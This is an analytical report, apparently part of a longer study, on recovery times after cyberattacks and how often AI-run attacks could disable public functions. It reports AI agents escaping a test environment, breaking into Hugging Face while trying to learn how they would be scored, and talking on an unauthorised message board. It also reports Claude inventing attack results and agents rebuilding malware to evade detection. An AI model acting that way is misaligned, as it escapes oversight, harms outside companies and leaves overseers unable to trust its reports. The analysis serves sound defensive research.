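Restoring a product did not necessarily restore the function it served. UnitedHealth listed its electronic payments product as restored in the week of March 4, but payment volume was still 14 percent below normal eight weeks later. With medical claims, the function recovered before the product. Claims were flowing at near-normal levels across the health system by May 1, partly because UnitedHealth had sent customers to its competitors, but the company's own clearinghouse was not fully restored until November. Recovery therefore took about ten weeks for patients and doctors and at least nine months for Change Healthcare as a business.

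The 99 percent figure also calls for caution. On the day Witty gave it to the Senate, the National Community Pharmacists Association told Congress in *Change Healthcare cyberattack still harming independent* (2024) that independent pharmacies were still struggling every day with operations and finances. Both statements could be true, because a pharmacy that can submit claims may still be waiting for money or correcting errors. Both also came from interested parties, since Witty was defending his company's response and the association blamed the disruption on UnitedHealth's ownership of so many parts of the health system.

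Hospitals also expected a slow recovery. The American Hospital Association surveyed all US hospitals between March 9 and 12 and received nearly 1,000 replies, according to its *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals' Finance* (2024). The association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness* reports that 60 percent said they would need between two weeks and three months to return to normal once Change Healthcare was fully working. Most services were still down at the time, so the answers are forecasts, and badly affected hospitals may have been more likely to reply.

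One Wyoming hospital's backlog makes the forecasts plausible. The hospital accumulated 17,000 claims worth $20 million during a 26-day delay, according to a senator quoted in *Congressional hearings on the Change Healthcare cyberattack*, by the healthcare finance association HFMA. If those claims amounted to 26 days of normal work, staff who could process 10 percent more than the daily inflow would need 260 days to catch up. They would have to work about 30 percent faster than normal to catch up in three months, and nearly three times as fast as normal to catch up in two weeks. Total recovery time can depend more on spare capacity after the outage than on the length of the outage.

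Both UnitedHealth and Maersk rebuilt their systems far faster than they would have in ordinary times. Maersk's chairman thought such a rebuild would normally take six months. Witty thought UnitedHealth's would have taken many months without the emergency effort, which drew on experts from Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon and two security firms. These recovery times therefore depend on outside help being available. A campaign against many companies at once would make them compete for the same specialists.

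### When repair turns into replacement

The British Library had still not fully recovered more than two years after a ransomware group attacked it in October 2023. Staff worked with pen and paper for weeks. The main catalogue came back in limited form after two and a half months, according to Computer Weekly's *British Library catalogues back online after ransomware attack*. About a year after the attack, a building holding 750 million pages of newspapers and periodicals reopened, and readers could again use all the printed collections that had been available before, according to Fine Books & Collections' *British Library Cyber Attack* (2024).

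Digital services took longer. In November 2025, the British Library's *Restoring our services* (2025) described workaround versions of some services and a new catalogue due the following month, which planned industrial action by staff had already delayed. Research Information's *British Library restores public services as Alma and Primo VE go live* reports that the catalogue platform later went live and that the library began to restore public services on it in phases. In an interview summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *British Library boss* (2026), the library's interim chief executive expected the full set of electronic publications to return in March 2026, 29 months after the attack.

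Part of that time went into improving on what the library had before. In December 2023 managers moved from crisis response to a program to renew the whole technological infrastructure, according to the library's incident review (British Library, 2024). The library had already been planning new technology before the attack. Counting the whole program as recovery would overstate how long the attack deprived readers of service, and counting only the first catalogue would understate it. The tempo test needs the date when readers could again do what they could before the attack, even through a temporary system.

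Large organisations can't simply restart from backups, partly because their systems are complex. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) points out that the parts of a large system may depend on one another in ways nobody has tested, because a disaster can be the first time they all restart together. Engineers must also establish that the data, settings, software and hardware are in a state they understand. A company that has rehearsed a full restart may therefore recover much faster than a similar company that has the same backups but hasn't rehearsed.

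### Power equipment

A representative of the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid told the National Academies workshop that restoring a large grid after a cyberattack would generally take a few hours to a few days. He added that recovery also depends on whether the attackers can still do damage. His estimate is an expert judgment that assumes the grid's main equipment survives. Replacing large transformers destroyed in an attack takes far longer.

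Official figures suggest that replacing an extra-high-voltage transformer can take longer than the 18 months to three years that Bahrami and colleagues give. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, reported in 2024 that large transformers had lead times of 80 to 210 weeks, or about one and a half to four years. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, found in 2025 that buyers could wait up to four years. The comparison is inexact because "large" covers more types of transformer than "extra-high-voltage".

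A lead time runs from order to delivery, so it leaves out the time needed to transport and install a machine weighing hundreds of tons. But lead times are for ordinary customers who wait behind other orders. In an emergency, a government could move an order to the front of the queue. Utilities also keep some spares.

A grid can lose transformers without losing power. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. The utility avoided a large blackout by rerouting electricity around the site. Crews took 27 days to repair the substation, but customers lost little or no service in that time because the grid had spare routes. The attack still reduced the grid's margin of safety, because a second attack on one of those routes during the repairs could have had a much greater effect.

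Transformer lead times therefore set an upper limit on recovery time for places with no spare transformer and no alternative route for power. In such a place, one successful attack every three or four years would bring the tempo ratio to 1. Where engineers can reroute power, recovery may take hours. None of these figures comes from a grid under continuing bombardment, where crews have to repair equipment between attacks.

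### Institutions and the law

When an attack damages a government function, recovery time depends only partly on computer repairs. Officials must also follow the law, and the public must accept the result.

In April 2022 an attack by the ransomware group Conti took the online tax and customs systems of Costa Rica's Ministry of Finance offline. The tax system returned in mid-June, about eight weeks later. In the meantime, importers used manual procedures and the ministry postponed filing deadlines. The postponement protected taxpayers from penalties while the system was down, but the state still had to wait for some of its revenue.

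Laws can also slow repair. Costa Rica's new president declared a national emergency on May 8, three weeks after the attack, and the declaration allowed agencies to buy goods and services under faster procedures. Where purchasing rules delay the hiring of specialists, a government can shorten recovery by preparing emergency powers before an attack. Even with faster purchasing, the ministry's engineers had to rebuild the systems before online filing could resume.

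A second attack, by a group called Hive, hit the public health service on May 31 and forced it to take digital medical records offline. This was six weeks after the first attack, and the tax system was still down. Dividing the tax system's eight-week recovery by the six weeks between attacks gives a national tempo ratio of about 1.3. Because the attacks hit different functions, the ratio applies only to the resources those functions shared, such as the government's security staff and emergency budget.

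Legitimacy mattered much more in Romania. On December 6, 2024, the Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election two days before the runoff, citing irregular campaign financing and manipulation of voters through social media. Romanians voted again on May 4, 2025, and elected a president in a runoff on May 18, more than five months after the annulment. He took office on May 26.

During that delay, the government had to set a new date, candidates had to register, courts had to hear challenges, and campaigns had to reach voters. Polling stations and vote counting did not need repair, since Romania held a parliamentary election on December 1, a week after the first presidential round, and the parliamentary result stood. A rerun within two weeks would have been technically possible, but candidates shut out by the timetable could have rejected the outcome, and the country might have needed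 a third presidential election.

The delay also hurt the presidency's legitimacy. The outgoing president stayed on after his term should have ended and resigned in February under political pressure, leaving an interim president in charge. The office always had an occupant, so its function was never interrupted if all it requires is a president who can sign laws. If it requires a president chosen in an election that most voters accept, the interruption lasted at least five months, and perhaps longer, since many supporters of the first-round winner never accepted the annulment.

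Romania is an imperfect example of a strike, because people still dispute who was behind the online campaign and how much it changed votes. But it does show how slowly an attacker could act and still prevent recovery. If interference led a court to annul each rerun, one success every five or six months would keep the country from ever completing an election. Faster computers or larger repair crews would not shorten the time between reruns.

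### Trust

Some of the harm from an attack is that people trust the attacked institution less afterwards. Researchers usually measure trust by asking a new sample of people the same question every year or two. These surveys can track a population's average trust over decades, but they can't show whether the individuals who lost trust regained it, and other events also affect the answers.

The Watergate scandal is the longest case. In the American National Election Studies, the share of people who said they could trust the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time fell from 53 percent in 1972 to 36 percent in 1974. In polls compiled by the Pew Research Center, the share did not exceed 50 percent again until shortly after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and it soon fell back. Watergate can't account for all of this, because trust had been declining since the mid-1960s,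 during the Vietnam War, and the high inflation of the 1970s followed the scandal.

Estimates of how long trust takes to recover depend heavily on the baseline, as confidence in American banks shows. Gallup found that 41 percent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in banks in 2007, before the financial crisis reached its height, and 21 percent did in 2012. By 2020 the figure was 38 percent, which was almost back to the 2007 level after thirteen years but made up only about half of the fall from 53 percent in 2004. By 2023 it was down to 26 percent. Neither 2004 nor 2007 is obviously the right baseline, and a rise that lasts for one survey may not count as a recovery.

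Americans kept their deposits, took out mortgages and paid by card even when only a fifth of them expressed strong confidence in banks. Low trust affects how institutions function when people act on their doubts, for example by withdrawing savings or refusing to vote. To measure how long trust takes to recover, analysts would therefore do better to track behavior than stated opinion, at least where records of behavior exist.

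In one small example, Change Healthcare's customers came back more slowly than UnitedHealth had expected, as its chief executive admitted in July 2024 (Becker's Hospital Review, *UnitedHealth was over-optimistic about Change Healthcare restoration, CEO says*). In November, the company was still trying to win customers back. But some may have stayed away for reasons other than distrust, since a hospital that has already paid to connect to a competitor has little reason to pay again to return.

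Some losses are permanent. The attack on Change Healthcare exposed the personal data of about 190 million people, by UnitedHealth's later count, and no repair can make that data private again. Danzig made a similar point about the 2014 attack on Sony, which he thought hurt more by exposing private thoughts than by disrupting business. People may come to trust a company again after such an attack, but that wouldn't undo the harm.

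### Recovery times compared

Most rows in this table rest on a single incident. "Typical" means the time by which most users had the function back or, if experts or official bodies give an ordinary range, that range. "Slow" means the longest documented delay for some users or some part of the service.

| Function | Typical recovery | Slow recovery | What limits it | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
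| Container shipping (Maersk) | 5 to 10 days | 2 to 3 weeks | Reinstalling systems, clearing bookings | Fair: precise dates, mostly from the company |
| Car production (Jaguar Land Rover) | 5 weeks to first restart | 11 weeks to normal output | Factory systems, suppliers | Fair: company statements |
| Pharmacy claims (Change Healthcare) | 15 days | More than 10 weeks | Rebuilding, unpaid claims | Fair: rival accounts from interested parties |
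| Medical claims and payments (Change Healthcare) | 5 to 10 weeks | 9 months or more | Rebuilding, backlogs, returning customers | Fair: detailed dates, little data on users |
| Library collections (British Library) | 12 months for print | 29 months or more for digital | Replacement of old systems | Good on dates, but recovery and improvement overlap |
| Grid power, main equipment intact | Hours to days | Unknown under sustained attack | Inspection and controlled restart | Weak: expert judgment |
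| Large transformers | 1.5 to 3 years | About 4 years | Manufacturing capacity | Good on lead times, weak on loss of power |
| Online tax filing (Costa Rica) | 8 weeks | Not established | Rebuilding, purchasing rules | Fair: one case |
| Elected presidency (Romania) | 5 to 6 months | Open-ended if voters reject the result | Electoral law and legitimacy | Good on dates, disputed on cause |
| Public trust | Years | Decades, or never | Memory, later events, choice of baseline | Weak on cause: repeated surveys of different people |

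## How often AI-run attacks could do damage

There is much less evidence on how often AI-run attacks could do damage than on how long recovery takes. Most published figures count attempts or break-ins rather than attacks that do damage.

### Attempts, intrusions and strikes

An *intrusion* is an attempt that gets the attacker into a system. Most attempts fail to get in. In many intrusions, the attacker copies data and leaves the service running, so the intrusion never becomes a strike.

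A campaign in September 2025 shows how much these counts can differ. The AI company Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state and labelled GTG-1002, using its model Claude to break into other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and made thousands of requests at the peak, several per second. The group targeted about 30 companies and government agencies, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions. The group used these to steal information, so the campaign adds nothing to the strike count despite its speed.

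Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse, or about one every ten and a half hours. The banned users tried to misuse Claude against many different targets, and some may have harmed nobody. An analyst who used the time between bans as the strike interval would therefore get far too high a tempo ratio.

Counting intrusions can also understate how often attacks do damage. One intrusion at Change Healthcare interrupted pharmacy claims, medical claims and payments across the United States, so an analyst should count it once for each function.

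### The attack cycle

To strike the same function repeatedly, an attacker has to go through a cycle of four stages:

1. Finding a weakness in the target.
2. Gaining access through that weakness.
3. Causing the effect, which means turning access into a loss of function.
4. Preparing the next strike, for example by replacing tools that defenders now recognise and finding a way around the repairs.

Suppose a human team needs 15 days to cause the effect, because it must learn how the target's equipment works, and 5 days for each of the three other stages. The cycle takes 30 days. If AI makes finding weaknesses and gaining access ten times faster, the cycle still takes 21 days. A team that gave each stage to different people could start new cycles before finishing old ones and strike every 15 days, the length of the slowest stage. Finding weaknesses faster would not let that team strike more often.

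Failed attack cycles lengthen the interval between strikes. If one cycle in five ends in a strike, and a failed cycle takes as long as a successful one, the 21-day cycle produces a strike every 105 days. Five such campaigns running at once against the same function would bring the interval back to 21 days, provided they used different weaknesses, since a single repair could stop every campaign that relied on the same flaw. Copying an AI agent costs much less than training another hacker, so AI may raise the strike rate more through parallel campaigns than through faster ones.

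### Finding weaknesses and gaining access

AI shortens the search for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude examine the software of network equipment around the clock. One of the group's automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Defenders have had similar results. Bahrami and colleagues report that in the final of a 2025 contest organised by the US defense research agency DARPA, AI systems found 86 percent of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code, up from 37 percent a year earlier. But after finding a possible flaw in a product, attackers still have to turn it into a way into a particular power company or hospital.

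Attackers can also wait for someone else to find the flaw. When a software company publishes a fix, it reveals the flaw, and attackers race to exploit it before customers install the fix. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time between a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Most of that fall came before AI agents could do this work, so it does not measure the effect of AI. The average also leaves out flaws that attackers never exploited. A particular hospital may be attacked through the same flaw months after the first victim, or never if it patches quickly.

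Once attackers have a lead, AI can turn it into access within hours. In an example from the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, working out a way in and exploring the network, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. The later cases are just as fast:

- Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.
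- Another affiliate breached a software provider and collected access tokens for more than 40 of its corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.
- A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days by repeating one method with small changes. His goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and he never got it.

These timings come from Anthropic, which picked the most notable cases it had found, so typical attacks are probably slower. But Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so an attacker who runs an AI model on private machines would not appear in its reports.

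AI errors also slow attackers down. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Causing the effect

There is much less evidence that AI shortens the step from access to damage. In June 2022, attackers caused a spill of molten steel and a fire at a mill in Iran. Bahrami and colleagues think the attack required deep knowledge of the industrial process, and note that the attackers used live camera footage to check that the floor was clear. An AI model can explain how a type of controller works, but the settings and improvised fixes at a particular plant may not appear in any document available to the model, in which case the attacker has to learn them from the plant itself.

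Some attacks can do damage without plant-specific engineering knowledge. In 2021, criminals hit the accounting and billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, and still disrupted the fuel supply, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026). At Change Healthcare, criminals encrypted the systems nine days after they got in. If an AI agent could do the same work in a few hours, it would shorten the attack cycle by more than a week. Services that run on ordinary office computers are therefore more exposed to faster attacks than services that attackers need plant-specific engineering to disrupt.

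Some of Anthropic's cases came close to a strike. The Chinese-speaking group showed it could change a retailer's live systems. The ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could control the current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Either ability could lead to a strike only if the attackers used it to interrupt service.

AI saves least time where an attacker needs physical access or materials. A model can help plan sabotage, but someone still has to obtain the equipment and reach the site. In biology, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory protocol for recreating a virus with AI models as with the internet alone. A protocol is only a plan, though, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that knowledge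 alone does not give a model the skill of a researcher who supports others in the lab. Each repeat of a biological attack would also need more material, and AI does little to speed up production.

### Preparing the next strike

Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognise an attacker's tools, because the attacker had to build new ones. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 automated that work. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic thinks that, at least in theory, capable attackers could now evade detections faster than defenders can develop them.

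An attacker can also set up the next intrusion during the current one. A French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude against political organisations in spring 2026 tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would reinfect the system.

This stage matters most when the attacker wants to hit a service as soon as it returns, as in the earlier example of a town's only transformer. But the GTG-20006 case shows only malware being rebuilt, which is easier than finding a new way in after engineers have closed the old one.

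### What AISI's tests measure

One of AISI's tests measures how well AI models can attack a simulated company network on their own. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

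A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same test in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a simulated network focused on industrial equipment in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that network before.

These results help estimate the share of attack cycles that succeed. An attacker who succeeds 3 times in 10 needs 3.3 attempts per takeover on average, and one who succeeds 6 times in 10 needs 1.7, so the improvement would halve the average time between takeovers. But ten attempts are too few to be sure of this, because three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, and six in ten with about 26 to 88 percent.

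The simulated networks were also much easier targets than most real ones. They were small and undefended, the attacker already had initial access, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Even a complete takeover of a network does not by itself do damage.

AISI also tracks progress with a set of shorter hacking tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, and the set has only six tasks of eight hours or more,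 so AISI can no longer use it to measure their limits well.

These doubling times don't convert directly into strike intervals, because task length measures how long a human would take, not how long the model takes. Progress may also affect strikes suddenly rather than gradually. If the hardest step in an attack would take an expert forty hours, a model that improves from two-hour tasks to twenty-hour tasks may still fail at it every time, and one more doubling could make the whole attack possible.

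New abilities also spread quickly. In July 2026, AISI found that a leading open-weight model was four to seven months behind the best models at hacking. The gap was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Users can run many copies of an open-weight model, which makes parallel campaigns easier.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several AI models, with some of their safeguards reduced, in a test environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some agents escaped this environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

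Researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, and about 700 agents joined it. Hugging Face's investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 attack actions from the company's logs.

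None of these figures is a count of strikes. The 700 agents worked on one campaign, and METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI's software would score their test. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other outside systems, so the incident involved more than one intrusion.

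The agents went from their first messages on the board to attacking an outside company, Hugging Face, in about three days, although it was not their target at the start. This is some evidence of how long the early stages of the cycle take, but the incident doesn't show whether the agents could have returned after the company closed their ways in. Activity fell on July 12 because many of the agents' runs ended, and METR does not know why so many ended then.

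OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the agents' behavior as unsafe. If so, the incident is better evidence of what attackers could do with models they control than of what OpenAI's customers could do.

### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, a scholar of cyber conflict, argues that speed, intensity and control trade off in cyber operations, which is a reason to expect damaging attacks to be infrequent. He writes that "a gain in one variable tends to produce losses across the other two" (quoted in Bahrami and colleagues). An attacker who hurries has less time to study the target, so the attack may do little or do something unintended. A more powerful attack needs deeper access, which takes longer to get and is harder to hide. The NotPetya malware was intense but poorly controlled, since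 it was aimed at Ukraine but also disabled Maersk.

If Maschmeyer is right, attackers can strike more often only by doing less damage each time. If doubling the number of strikes halves the loss from each, the mean loss stays the same as long as there are enough repair crews. But if each strike needs its own inspection and restart, frequent small strikes could create a growing backlog when crews are short.

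Bahrami and colleagues reply that the trade-off comes from the limits of human teams. An AI system could watch a target for changes, maintain several ways in, and write new attack code when the old code fails, all for many targets at once. Attackers could then move faster without losing as much power or precision. Bahrami and colleagues leave open whether AI would remove the trade-off or only loosen it.

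The paper's cases don't settle the question. Bahrami and colleagues rated Russian, Chinese and Israeli operations and found speed and intensity fully demonstrated only in the Israeli ones. They saw no evidence of control in the Russian and Chinese campaigns, both of which used AI. They infer AI's role in the Israeli operations mostly from Israel's wider use of AI for intelligence and targeting, and some of those operations date from 2021, before capable AI agents existed. The Israeli record suggests that skilled people with years to prepare can partly overcome the trade-off, but it doesn't show that automation would let others do so quickly.

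Newer cases give mixed evidence. The operators of GTG-1002 kept control of key decisions by spending a few minutes on each, and GTG-20006 recovered quickly from detection, as Bahrami and colleagues would expect. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents worked fast and on a large scale, but nobody had told them to attack the company. An attacker would need much better control than that to time strikes to the end of each repair.

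### Repeat strikes at human pace

Attackers disabled Iranian petrol stations in October 2021 and again about 26 months later, in December 2023. This is a rare documented case of attackers disabling the same function twice. Even if the stations had needed a month to recover, the tempo ratio would have been only about 0.04.

The 26-month interval probably reflects the attackers' choices more than their abilities. According to Bahrami and colleagues, the attackers built data-wiping malware for the first operation and reached a network that was partly cut off from the internet, which suggests long preparation. They also chose to spare some stations and warned the emergency services. After the second operation, which came two months after the Hamas attack on Israel, the group said it could have disabled every station. The attackers may therefore have been able to return much sooner. AI could shorten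 the preparation, but it wouldn't change when a government wants to strike.

Bahrami and colleagues list six operations against Iran between July 2021 and June 2025, an average of about one every nine months. The operations hit railways, petrol stations, steel mills, a bank and a cryptocurrency exchange. Only the petrol stations were hit twice, and those two attacks were almost three times as far apart as the average. An analyst who used nine months as the strike interval for fuel would therefore make the ratio of recovery time to strike interval almost three times too high. The bank and the exchange were hit on consecutive days, so attackers with access to several targets can also strike them almost together.

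### Plausible strike intervals

None of this evidence shows an AI-run campaign keeping a public function out of operation. One reason may be that spies and data thieves usually gain more when their victims keep working. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that some skeptics point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests but was released without a cyber catastrophe. That is a fair reason to doubt that new abilities lead immediately to damage, but it is weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do, because most people with access to a model don't want to cause a blackout.

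Any estimate of the time between AI-run strikes is therefore a judgment. The ranges below assume a capable attacker who wants to disrupt one function and keeps trying. They leave out armies at war, which can strike far more often by other means.

| Domain | Plausible strike interval | Main basis | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software services, such as insurance claims or online tax filing | Days to months | AI-run intrusions that took hours; human-run attacks that stopped services | Moderate for intrusions, weak for repeat strikes |
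| Cyber-physical systems, such as fuel pumps or power grids | Weeks to years | Petrol stations struck 26 months apart; AISI's industrial simulation | Weak |
| Physical sabotage or biological attack | Months to years | Time needed for access and materials; tests of laboratory planning | Very weak |
| Persuasion, aimed at elections or trust in banks | Weeks to years | Timing of elections; speed at which people act on doubts | Very weak |

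For software, the short end of the range applies if the attacker already has several ways in, and the long end applies if the attacker must find a new one after each repair. The group that found a dozen possible flaws a month is a rough middle case. If one in twelve of those flaws had led to a strike on a particular service, the strikes would have been about a month apart.

Persuasion attempts cost almost nothing and can go on all day, but a function fails only when people or institutions act. Savers might empty a bank within days of a rumour. An election can fail only when one is held, and Romania took five months to hold its next vote.

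Medical claims in the United States took about ten weeks to recover after the Change Healthcare attack. A strike every five days would give a tempo ratio of 14, and a strike every six months would give about 0.4. Both intervals fall within the range for software, so it is still unclear whether such a service would recover between strikes. The most useful new data would be records of how long attackers take to disable the same service again after engineers repair it.

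## When one strike makes the next recovery slower

A recovery time measured after one isolated attack can greatly underestimate how long recovery takes after the fifth attack in a series. The calculations for the town's power grid assumed that every repair takes four weeks, however many strikes came before it. If the damage compounds, so that each strike makes later repairs slower, the town can lose its whole supply at a strike rate that looked survivable.

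Disaster researchers have met the same problem with earthquakes, floods and storms. *Why We Can No Longer Ignore Consecutive Disasters* (de Ruiter, Couasnon and colleagues, 2020) defines consecutive disasters as two or more disasters whose direct impacts overlap in space before recovery from the earlier one is complete. Haiti was still recovering from several tropical cyclones when an earthquake struck in 2010. The earthquake left 1.5 million people homeless and contributed to the return of cholera after more than a century, which put more pressure on the health services. Standard risk assessments miss such effects because they often treat a place as fully recovered before each new event, no matter how little time has passed.

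Whether two disasters count as consecutive depends on the area under study. About 20 cyclones hit the Philippines each year, so the national government is always recovering from one when the next arrives, but a single village may be hit only once in a season.

*Exploring recovery complexity in the context of consecutive disasters* (Buijs, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where unfinished recovery made the next disaster worse. Nepal's 2015 earthquake weakened many buildings that were still standing when flash floods came in 2017, and in some cases the earlier damage increased the flood damage by up to 300 percent. The researchers chose their cases to illustrate how this happens, so the cases don't show how common it is.

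### How earlier damage slows repair

Spare parts can run out suddenly. Suppose a power company has three spare transformers, crews need four weeks to install one, and a new one takes two years to arrive. An attacker destroys a transformer every eight weeks. The first three recoveries take four weeks each, which gives a comfortable tempo ratio of 0.5. The fourth takes 84 weeks, even if the company ordered a replacement on the day of the first strike. With three spares and a two-year wait, the company can cover about one strike every eight months over the long run. Ukraine's power companies have faced this kind of shortage in wartime. Labor can run short in the same way. The Christchurch earthquakes of 2010 and 2011, for example, worsened New Zealand's existing shortage of skilled construction workers.

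Crews also tire. Maersk's staff could hardly have repeated their ten-day rebuild every month. Studies reviewed by Buijs and colleagues found that repeated disasters worsen post-traumatic stress and depression, and repair workers often live in the communities they are repairing. New hazards can also keep crews away from a site. In New Mexico in 2024, flash floods followed wildfires so closely that firefighters had to evacuate temporarily. After Haiti's 2021 earthquake, gang violence blocked the roads that aid workers needed. An attacker can cause such delays on purpose by striking again while crews are at the site or by disabling the systems they use to communicate and order parts.

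If an intruder has tampered with a backup, as the French-speaking hacktivist did, staff who restore it bring the infection back. Suppose a restoration takes ten days, half of the backups are corrupted, and staff discover the corruption only after they finish. They will need two attempts on average, so the expected recovery time doubles to 20 days. The attacker also gets a strike timed to the end of the repair without having to monitor the repair. Staff can avoid this by restoring a backup from before the intrusion, but they must first work out when the intrusion began and then re-create all the records made since that backup.

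Systems that depend on one another slow each other's recovery. In Nepal, monsoon rains after the 2015 earthquake damaged the roads that carried building materials, and people had to stop rebuilding homes to deal with the roads. Losing backup routes has a less visible effect. If floods close two of the three main roads into a city, traffic may still get through, but the next flood can cut the city off. The power grid around the Metcalf substation was similarly exposed during the repairs.

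Finally, a strike can use up money and drive away people needed for the next recovery. After floods in 2007, Mozambique began to move 30,000 families to higher ground. Floods in 2008 displaced another 21,000 families, and the extra cost delayed the program by several years. In the Philippines, farming households borrowed to recover from a typhoon in 2013 and a drought in 2015 and 2016, then had to borrow again after further typhoons. Insurers can also withdraw, as some did from California after repeated wildfires. People who move away take their skills and taxes with them, so the remaining residents pay a larger share of the repair bill.

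### The town grid with compounding

In the town, each strike cuts 10 percent of the supply, and there are enough crews to start every repair at once. Now suppose that crews share vehicles, parts and roads, so that each unrepaired outage lengthens repairs by 10 percent. If N is the average number of unrepaired outages, a repair takes 4 × (1 + 0.1N) weeks. Let r be the tempo ratio before compounding, which is four weeks divided by the strike interval. The average number of outages is then:

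N = r × (1 + 0.1N), which gives N = r / (1 − 0.1r)

N appears on both sides of the equation because outages slow repairs, which leaves more outages unrepaired. At one strike a week, r is 4 and N is 4 / 0.6, or about 6.7, so the mean loss rises from 40 percent to about 67 percent.

| Strikes, on average | r | Mean loss, fixed repair time | Mean loss with compounding | Average repair time with compounding |
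|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every four weeks | 1 | 10% | 11% | 4.4 weeks |
| Every two weeks | 2 | 20% | 25% | 5 weeks |
| Every week | 4 | 40% | 67% | 6.7 weeks |
| Every 5.6 days | 5 | 50% | 100% | 8 weeks |

With compounding, the town loses its whole supply at r = 5, whereas with a fixed repair time it would do so only at r = 10, or a strike every 2.8 days. These are simplified averages calculated for this example, and the 10 percent increase in repair time per outage is an assumption rather than a measurement. If the increase were 15 percent, weekly strikes would be enough to black out the whole town.

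Bad periods don't show up in the averages here either. If strikes come at random but average one a week, compounding raises the share of time the town spends below half its supply from 21 percent to about 60 percent.

Compounding makes preventing strikes more valuable. Going from weekly to fortnightly strikes cuts the mean loss from 67 to 25 percent, whereas with a fixed repair time it would fall only from 40 to 20 percent. Halving the basic repair time from four weeks to two has the same effect, because r halves either way.

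In this version of the example, the slowdown disappears once crews clear the backlog, but some damage lasts longer. Suppose instead that every strike permanently makes later repairs 10 percent slower, because trained staff leave and nobody replaces them. With a strike every four weeks, r starts at 1, and the town looks safe for a long time. But the fifteenth repair takes about 15 weeks, and the town loses the last of its supply at the thirty-fourth strike, after about two and a half years. Under this assumption, a slower attacker only delays the collapse, unless the town replaces the staff it loses between strikes.

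### Recovery or collapse

When damage slows repair enough, a system may have two stable conditions, one in which it works and one in which it stays broken. Yabe, Rao and Ukkusuri (2021) looked for this pattern in Puerto Rico, which Hurricane Maria struck in September 2017, two weeks after Hurricane Irma. Their paper, *Resilience of Interdependent Urban Socio-Physical Systems using Large-Scale Mobility Data*, combines records of water outages with mobile phone data on visits to shops, schools and clinics. It uses the visits to measure how far people and businesses had recovered. One of its two equations describes the water outages:

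rate of change of Φ = b(1 − Φ) − (wΩ + q)Φ

Φ is the missing share of the service, and Ω is the capacity of people and institutions, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first equation, the first term describes how working equipment breaks down, at a rate set by b. The second term describes repair, where w measures how much repair depends on local people and q is the repair that goes ahead without them. If q is zero and Ω falls by half, repair runs at half speed. In the second equation, missing services slow the recovery of Ω, so each kind of damage prolongs the other.

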